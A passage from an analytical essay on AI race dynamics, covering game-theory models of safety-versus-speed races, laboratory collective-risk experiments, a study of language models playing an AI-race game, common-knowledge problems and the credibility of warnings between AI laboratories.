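Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone that ruin would be worse than they had thought, will not by itself slow the race. This follows if each state is sure the other will deploy. But suppose V is 3 and both states initially think C is 5. Deploying alone then gains a state 0.4, so each is tempted to break an agreement not to deploy. If the disaster persuades them that C is 9, deploying alone loses 0.4 and the temptation is gone. A warning might therefore help a lot if the two states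 are negotiating, though it would do nothing if they never speak to each other.

A state's choice may also influence its rival's, which the subtraction rules out. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop for good, and each immediately sees when the other stops. If the leading firm crosses some unknown threshold, a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm keeps going as long as further progress raises its profits proportionally faster than it adds risk. At some point this stops being true even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If one firm stops there, the other will see it and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

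Here the size of the danger does restrain the race. In one of the paper's examples, the firms go no further than about 3.5 units of technology, and doubling the danger at every level lowers this limit to about 1.7. The firms share the risk, as Tan's states do, but a firm that stops also causes its rival to stop, which removes a danger it could not have removed alone. This depends on the rival noticing in time and being willing to follow. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both may race until disaster occurs.

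### Trading safety for speed

Tan's states decide only when to deploy, whereas the earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that decide how careful to be. Each of *n* teams draws its capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

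Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a one in *n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes disaster more likely, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). Every team agrees on these numbers and none wants a disaster, but with enough teams or enough enmity they all cut safety.

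The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means the possible spread in capability is twice the most a team could gain by cutting safety.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
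| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, except where the risk stays at zero. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team cuts safety if the second team is close behind, and is careful if it has a large lead. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, so the danger comes from races that a weak team wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits this pattern, since participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option.

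There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because the most capable team is less likely to be weak. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. But a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, is never more dangerous than either of these.

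The scoring used by Armstrong and colleagues obscures how much the severity of a disaster matters, because it never rates a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent when a disaster scores 0, but if it scores −1.5, the same calculation leads every team to choose full safety. The disaster still cancels out when a team compares winning with losing to an equally careful rival, but not when the team decides how careful to be, because a careless winner causes a disaster that a careful one would have avoided. So even if Tan is right about whether to race, fear of catastrophe can still affect how carefully teams race.

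The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies with the same view of the danger go too fast. They compete for a prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed may do. In Gan's scenario, three companies take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

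The chance would be 12 per cent without the contest for the prize, and 33 per cent if the contest remained but each company counted all the harm from its own research. Each reason for haste strengthens the other, because a company that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much harm for the same gain. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's worked example and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

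Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies racing, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

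Sharing research has the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found for information about rivals' progress. If every company published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Sharing removes the advantage of speed, whereas learning that a rival is close behind does not remove the reward for winning. Gan points out that real releases come late, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

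### When a second builder brings its own risk

The cancellation requires that A's building adds nothing to the danger from B's. Suppose instead that each side's AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both build, there is a 64 per cent chance that both AIs are safe and a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe. With W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = −9, the joint race is now worth about −3.1 to each side, while holding back when the other builds is still worth −2.2, so B's building no longer gives A a reason to build. A would also lose by building alone, so it should hold back whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B.

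At 5 per cent, both sides still race, because once the other side is racing, joining is worth about −0.65 and holding back about −0.93. This holds up to about 8 per cent. From about 8 to 10 per cent, each side would build only if the other did not.

Complete independence is an extreme assumption. More generally, let *x* be the chance that the losing side's AI causes a catastrophe after the winner's has turned out to be safe. With the same payoffs, A should join B's race only if *x* is below about 8 per cent, whatever *p* is. If D is −99, the limit falls to about 0.8 per cent. If D is −9 but losing is as bad as −5, the limit rises to 43 per cent, so A would still join at an independent risk of 20 per cent.

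D therefore affects the decision whenever *x* is above zero, and the worse the catastrophe, the smaller the added risk needed to outweigh the prize. This is awkward for Tan, who describes the possible ruin as unbounded. If that is literally true, even the smallest extra danger from a second builder is worse than any finite loss from coming second. The cancellation effect most alarms people who think the catastrophe would be enormous, but on their view the effect holds only if *x* is almost exactly zero.

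### Which assumption fits AI

The argument for a single shared risk is that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. Papenhausen assumes this, which makes *x* zero, but accepts in the comments that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, holding back could become the only stable outcome at higher values of *p*.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If the danger lies in crossing an unknown level of capability, a firm slightly behind the leader adds no danger, because the leader has already tested every level that the follower reaches. Rival laboratories may also use similar methods, in which case a safe result for the winner is evidence that the loser's result would be safe too. *x* could then be well below *p* even if the winner could not stop anyone.

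The first superintelligence may not end the race. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own, which would change both the risk and the best choices. In Gan's model, every company's most advanced system could cause a catastrophe throughout the period. That seems closer to the present, when several companies are training comparable models and none can stop the others.

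A second builder can also make the first one less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no competitors would take every precaution. Adding one bitter rival raises the risk of disaster to 42 per cent if both teams know who is ahead and by how much, even though only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A should therefore ask how much its entry would raise the total risk, including by making B less careful. In the example with *p* at 20 per cent and D at −9, joining stops being worthwhile if it raises the total risk above about 26 per cent.

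Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes W − L large, and so makes joining the race attractive, but it also gives a rival a reason to attack before it loses.

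A shared risk is most plausible for the final step, if one system can take control of what comes after it. In the years before that, each serious competitor probably adds some danger, through its own systems or by making others hurry. A developer who says that the catastrophe will come with or without its work is treating the whole race like the final step. Even if stopping alone would not make the world safe, carrying on may still add to the risk.

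Added risk does not always make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if the risk also depends on the second firm's technology, a firm that stops makes continuing safer for its rival, which may then race for longer. They also consider a case where the technology already built keeps a permanent chance of causing a collapse, even after everyone has stopped. Stopping then gives up further profits without removing that danger, so firms respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it already is. Adding the same amount of risk at every level of technology makes these firms race for longer, because they have less to lose from a collapse.

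## What laboratory games show when the danger is known to all

The models described so far assume that players work out their best choice and take it, but real people may not. Laboratory experiments can test how people behave in a way that the AI industry cannot, because the experimenter sets the danger and tells every player what it is. If every player knows that missing a target brings a nine-in-ten chance of losing their money, and the group still misses it, disagreement about the odds cannot explain the failure.

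### A common target and a stated risk

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that many later experiments copy. Thirty groups of six students played it for ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account each round. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. The probability was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the remaining ten.

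An equal share of the target is €20, so a student whose group splits the cost equally and reaches the target keeps €20. A student can instead pay nothing and hope to keep the full €40.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
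| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The risk of loss changed what groups could gain by reaching the target, so the last column does not simply show people cooperating less when they are less afraid. Most of the failures were not failures of coordination. At 10 per cent, a group does better by ignoring the target than by reaching it, so its members are in a many-player version of a deadlock. At 50 per cent, they break even. Only the groups at 90 per cent had something to gain by acting together, and half of them fell just short of the target.

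If the other five players pay €100 between them, the sixth keeps €20 by paying the rest and expects only €4 by refusing. If the others pay nothing, the sixth cannot reach €120 alone and should keep the money. The game is therefore a stag hunt with six hunters, but it also has a bargaining problem that the two-player version lacks. A player can pay little in the early rounds and hope that the others will make up the difference, and if several players try this, the group may run out of rounds. The groups that narrowly missed the target had paid most of the cost and then probably lost what remained.

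Milinski and colleagues concluded that one way out is to convince people that failure will very probably bring them heavy losses. Their own results suggest that this would only make groups do as well as those in the 90 per cent treatment. Communication may help them do better. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and how they thought the game was going, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages helped the more generous players to keep paying after the group had fallen behind, but did not sway the determined free-riders.

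### Why an uncertain threshold brings back free-riding

The students in these groups knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players know that a dangerous threshold exists but are uncertain about either its location or the damage from crossing it. Uncertainty about the location caused cooperation to collapse, while uncertainty about the damage made little difference.

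In their follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

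With no threshold, only the cheap chips would create a prisoner's dilemma, because each costs its buyer €0.10 and returns €0.05 to the buyer but €0.50 to the group as a whole. The expensive chips would cost more than they return to the group. A threshold of 150 chips changes this, because the group can reach it only by buying all 100 cheap chips and 50 expensive ones.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and the other nine players contribute 135. The tenth player can supply the missing 15 for €6, which returns €0.75 and prevents a €15 loss. Withholding even one chip would save less than a euro and incur that loss, so no player gains by contributing less when the group is about to succeed. If the others contribute nothing, the tenth player should also contribute nothing. This is again a stag hunt, in which the players need to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

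Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Each player wants the group to have the chip but doesn't want to pay for it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

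If the range is *R* chips wide, an expensive chip returns €15/*R* + €0.05 to its buyer, which is more than its €1 price when *R* is below about 15.8. In theory, groups should therefore cooperate when the range runs from 145 to 155 but not when it runs from 140 to 160. Ten groups played each version for a single round, after non-binding proposals and pledges.

| Threshold | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
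|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain, 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

In the two versions with the narrowest ranges, average contributions did not differ significantly from the 150 and 155 chips that full cooperation requires. In the other three, they fell significantly short of the 160, 165 and 200 chips needed for safety, but stayed above the zero that theory predicts for selfish players. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this partly to the low value of the chips, which meant that generosity cost players little. When the range was widest, most players gave either nothing or ten chips, only two of the hundred gave 20, and the most successful group gave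 107 in total.

The players in the failing groups all knew the same range, odds and loss, so they did not disagree about anything that mattered. Their shared uncertainty about where the danger began was enough to make each of them hold back, though a negotiator who heard them say that nobody knew where it began might have mistaken this for disagreement. Developers could be in the same position even if they agreed completely about AI, including about how little anyone knows about the capability level at which control would fail.

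Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters less because the size seldom changes the decision. With a known threshold of 150, any loss above €5.25 justifies contributing a full share of 15 chips, provided the others do the same. A player who knows only that the loss will be between €10 and €20 should therefore contribute regardless of the exact amount.

The size of the loss can matter a great deal. By the same formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make cooperation stable even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might therefore deter people even if its threshold were very uncertain. But this works only if each player's restraint lowers the chance of disaster. That is true of each chip contributed in the game, but not of a player who holds back alone in Papenhausen's model.

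### Whether better warnings help

A single round gives players no chance to learn from each other or from new evidence. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore returned to ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 40 groups of six and $40 for each player. A group that missed its threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, twenty of those thirty unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range, to $84–156 for ten groups and $108–132 for the other ten.

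Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold raised $120, compared with three of the ten that never learned more than the original range. The wide warning did not help, while the narrow one increased contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. This matches the earlier calculation, in which information changes the game only when it narrows the range enough. For AI, this suggests that safety tests could halve the uncertainty about where the danger begins and still leave every developer with the same reason to continue.

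The success rate with a known threshold was also much higher than the five in ten that Milinski and colleagues found when the risk of loss was 90 per cent. Players in the newer experiment could propose targets and make pledges before the first and sixth rounds, which may account for some of the difference. The penalty for failure also differed, from a 90 per cent chance of losing everything in Milinski's experiment to a certain loss of 90 per cent in the newer one.

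One experiment outside the university seems to contradict these results. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, had 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast play a fishing game in groups of four. In some groups, a climate event might cut the rate at which the fish recovered once the stock fell below 28. The fishers took fewer fish when they faced this danger, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know how likely the event was. However, they always knew the threshold was 28. They were unsure whether crossing it would do harm, which is closer to the uncertainty about damage that made little difference to Barrett and Dannenberg's students. The fishers could also talk to each other throughout.

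### An AI race with human players

In all these games people share a danger, but nobody wins anything by getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, adds a prize for doing so. The experiment grew out of a theoretical model in *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in which developers copy whichever strategy is doing well. If AI supremacy is close and careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, developers are all better off if everyone is careful once the chance of a setback from carelessness exceeds one third. But carefulness spreads by itself only when that chance is above 78 per cent. Between those two figures, carelessness spreads by imitation even though it leaves all the developers worse off.

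Domingos and Han recruited people online for the experiment and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. The choices also earned points straight away.

| Points for the player in each round | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
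|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. Players could see their own risk in every round.

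The next table shows the expected points for players who make the same choice throughout a race of average length. The last row shows the choices people actually made from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
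| Always safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Unsafe choices by the 338 people analysed | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk of losing everything is 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the many unsafe choices at that level are not evidence of failure. At 60 and 90 per cent, players would do far better if both were safe, yet they still chose unsafe more than half the time. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent cut the value of a joint race from 27 points to 7 but had no detectable effect on behaviour, although Domingos and Han had predicted one before they collected the data. A winner who played unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds at the 90 per cent maximum had about an even chance of losing everything.

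Safety was harder to sustain than the table suggests, because players could mix safe and unsafe rounds. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who takes one unsafe round finishes half a step ahead. Even at the highest maximum risk, that round brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A rival who suspects this has a reason to play unsafe first.

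Players' choices were also linked to their rivals' previous moves. Among players who had just chosen safe and were in an average position in the race, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. A separate test of each person's taste for gambles did not predict how they would play. This fits the failure-to-act explanation, since people seemed to be responding to a competitor rather than acting on a taste for risk. But Domingos and Han found the link between rivals' moves only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they warn against reading it as proof that one player's move caused the next.

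A more serious difficulty in applying the result to catastrophic AI is that the setback affected only the winner. The loser had nothing to fear from a reckless rival, unlike the states in Tan's suicide region. At the highest maximum, a player could escape all risk by deliberately staying second.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

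The models behind these averages played very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was high. Given the payoffs, this is close to the best strategy for two copies that can expect each other to reason alike. The Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose unsafe 70 per cent of the time at the highest level. GPT-5-nano was cautious throughout and hardly responded to the risk.

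Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, whereas every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. This difference matters for coordination because a player facing a copy of itself has much less to be unsure about than a person facing a stranger. The low rates of the Claude models may partly reflect that advantage.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Among the models given varying descriptions of the company's executive, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Five of the seven models were small or fast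 versions, and stronger ones now exist. The results are better evidence of how particular models respond to particular instructions than of how people or companies would race.

### From players to companies and states

The stakes in all these experiments were small. The AI-race prize was £2, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20 so that nobody could lose money overall. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same amount would not change the game, but the payoffs for companies and states differ in more than scale. Their possible losses include things that no experimenter could take away. If the possible loss grows faster than what players give up by holding back, the chip game results suggest there would be more cooperation, while a larger prize for the winner would tend to reduce it. The fishers earned close to a normal day's wage and kept cooperating, which is mild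 evidence that cooperation in these games does not depend on the sums being trivial.

The use of students as players is a lesser concern, because the fishers were not students and the AI-race players came from about 46 countries. A greater concern is that each player could decide alone. The head of a company who wants to hold back may have to persuade investors and staff, and a government may have to persuade voters, so leaders can share a view without reaching a shared decision.

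The games were also short. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on two Spanish experiments in which groups played one round a day for 28 days, whereas the AI race has lasted years. More time could help by letting companies build reputations and punish cheating, as in the repeated game Abraham and colleagues model. It could also make bad habits harder to change. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. Once all six could choose freely, those who had paid nothing, and were therefore richer, still paid much less than the rest. When players could make pledges, the richer ones promised to pay more, the poorer ones trusted them, and groups avoided catastrophe far more often.

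The largest gap in these experiments is that none combines a prize for coming first with a disaster that strikes everyone, so none tests the situation of a developer who fears both losing the race and dying in someone else's accident. The climate games have the shared disaster but no prize, while the AI-race game has the prize but spares the loser from the disaster.

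## When actors agree but do not know that others agree

In the climate games, every player read the same rules and knew the others had too, so the danger was close to common knowledge from the first round. The leaders of AI companies have no experimenter to tell them all the same thing at once. Two of them might each put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and want joint restraint, without knowing that the other agrees.

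A belief that everyone holds may not help them coordinate if they don't know that others hold it too. Suppose ten executives at a dinner all think the AI race should slow down, but each thinks the other nine disagree. If one of them says it should slow down and the others nod, they have learned that they agree, though nothing new about AI, and they can now make plans that they couldn't make before.

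### How sure a developer has to be

In the earlier worked example, a developer that puts *p* at 20 per cent needs to be about 38 per cent sure of its rival before it holds back. That figure comes from weighing two possible mistakes. Holding back alone costs the developer 0.6, and building while its rival holds back costs it 1. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 0.6,

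which means when *q* is above 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent.

However, a rival that wants joint restraint may still not hold back. Suppose a worried developer puts *p* at 20 per cent, while an unworried one puts it at 1 per cent and builds whatever happens. A is worried and is 90 per cent sure that B is too, but suspects that B sees only a 30 per cent chance that A is worried. B would need to see a 37.5 per cent chance to hold back, so A should expect B to build, and A will then build as well. If B makes the same guess about A, both end up with −1.60 instead of the 0 they could have had by holding back, even though both are worried and each is nearly certain that the other is.

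### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that doubts can do the same damage at much higher levels of what actors know about each other's knowledge. In his example, only one of two players learns which situation they are in. The example is easy to restage with two laboratories, using the starting odds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

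Two laboratories are using a new training method that has a 51 per cent chance of being harmless and a 49 per cent chance of being dangerous. Only laboratory A finds out which it is. A laboratory that keeps using the method always gets a payoff of 0. If the method is dangerous and both laboratories stop, each gains 2. A laboratory that stops alone, or stops when the method is harmless, loses 4. So even a laboratory that knows the method is dangerous should stop only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will stop too.

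If the method is dangerous, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. One message in a hundred goes missing, so the computers send an average of 100 between them. Each laboratory can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

If B receives nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that the method is harmless, because a missing email is much less likely, so it carries on. If A knows of the danger and has sent one email without getting a reply, either the email or B's reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because B could reply only if the email arrived. A therefore thinks it more likely than not that B knows nothing and will carry on. A is well short of two-thirds sure that B will stop, so it carries on too.

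Next suppose that B has received one email and heard nothing since it replied. B knows of the danger and knows that A knows. But there is a 50.25 per cent chance that B's reply never reached A, in which case A will carry on for the reason just given. So B carries on too. The same argument works after ten messages or a hundred, so the laboratories never stop. More reliable email does not help, because when a laboratory hears nothing back, the chance that its last message was lost is still slightly more than half.

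Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that real people would keep using a dangerous method after fifty confirmations. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a laboratory that stopped alone lost 1 instead of 4, it would need to be only one-third sure that the other would stop, and A could reasonably stop after sending a single email. Players in the stag hunt can also reasonably stop despite some doubt at *p* = 20 per cent, where 37.5 per cent confidence is enough. This no longer works when the required confidence rises above a half, as it does at *p* = 11 per cent, or at 20 per cent if losing is as bad as −5. A small doubt is therefore most harmful among players who are only just worried enough to want restraint, or who think losing is especially bad.

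Some governments seem to greatly fear falling behind a rival. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". His first remark expresses doubt that China would hold back, and his second suggests that it would take an unusual amount of evidence to remove that doubt.

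The laboratories could avoid the problem by hearing the news together in one room, where each could see the other hearing it. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the mail game, extends the result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, so a series of small summits may be a poor substitute for one that everyone attends.

### Agreement that people hide

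Pluralistic ignorance, unlike the mail game, involves a false belief. Most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. Sharpe first suggested roughly this about the AI race when he wondered whether everyone secretly thought it was mad, but he then withdrew the suggestion.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained how such mistakes can last. Under social pressure, people misstate what they want, which he calls preference falsification. Each person's silence then helps persuade the others that they are alone. How long this continues can depend on very small differences in how willing people are to speak out.

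Suppose ten researchers at a company all privately want a slower pace. One will say so unprompted, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. A second company is identical, except that the second researcher is slightly more nervous and needs two colleagues to speak first. Only one person there ever speaks. An outsider would think opinion at the two companies was completely different, although everyone at both wants a slower pace. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

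The best measurement of this gap between actual and perceived agreement comes from climate change. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would give 1 per cent of their income each month to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would do the same. On average, 69 per cent said they would, but people guessed that only 43 per cent of others would. The guesses were too low in every country. People who expected more of others were also more willing to give, so the mistake may itself reduce support. However, respondents did not have to give any money, and 43 per cent may be closer to the share who would actually pay.

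Andre's two questions would work well at AI companies, where a survey could ask staff whether they would support a slowdown that rivals joined, and what share of their colleagues they think would say yes. There is much less evidence of this kind on AI, and petitions are not a substitute because they count the people willing to sign without recording what anyone thinks others would do.

The heads of the AI companies seem unlikely to be in pluralistic ignorance about the danger itself, because several of them talk about it often. They might more plausibly misjudge each other's willingness to hold back. But Hassabis and Amodei have both said publicly that they would prefer a pause if everyone joined it, so each knows what the other says he wants, though he may still wonder whether the other means it.

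### Why a rival may disbelieve a warning

If one company finds evidence of an imminent danger and tells its competitors, they have reason to be suspicious, because the company would gain on them if the warning frightened them into slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on this suspicion. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private early-warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

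The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its old state well after the conditions that produced it have changed. In the model, the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger a joint response. The other result is that a laboratory that shares selected evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence the two laboratories share. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it.

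A simple calculation, separate from the model, shows how quickly suspicion can make a warning less informative. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an imminent danger. B will always send a warning if the danger is real, but A suspects that B might also send one if it is not. The table shows the probability A should assign to the danger after receiving the warning.

| Chance that B would warn even without a danger | A's belief after the warning |
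|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

If A will pay for a safety project only when it is more than half sure, it ignores B once it thinks B would raise a false alarm a quarter of the time. An honest B cannot solve this by sounding more alarmed, since a dishonest B would do the same. It helps much more if A can check B's warnings itself. If A's own tests exposed four out of five false alarms, its belief in the third row would rise from 33 to 71 per cent for a warning that passed them.

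The rival best placed to run such tests is probably one with similar AI models, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has the most reason to cut safety. A convincing warning can also speed up the race, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* when each state thinks its own AI is the safer one.

### Evidence that would also help a rival

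The best-documented attempt to tell outsiders about a danger inside an AI company dates from November 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

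Outsiders could hardly have worked this out for themselves. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue for a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. He also complains that the report surprised many readers, including people at METR, even though people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" about what they knew. He thinks those readers were wrong to discount the earlier warnings. But some discounting was reasonable, because Anthropic was preparing to go public and could gain from making its technology sound powerful.

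An independent assessment should overcome that suspicion, but this one did so only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

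If McCandlish is right, the advice to let rivals verify a warning is hard to follow, because the evidence most likely to persuade them to slow down would also help them speed up. Outsiders also cannot tell his two reasons apart, since a company that cared only about its trade secrets would redact the same pages and could give the same explanation.

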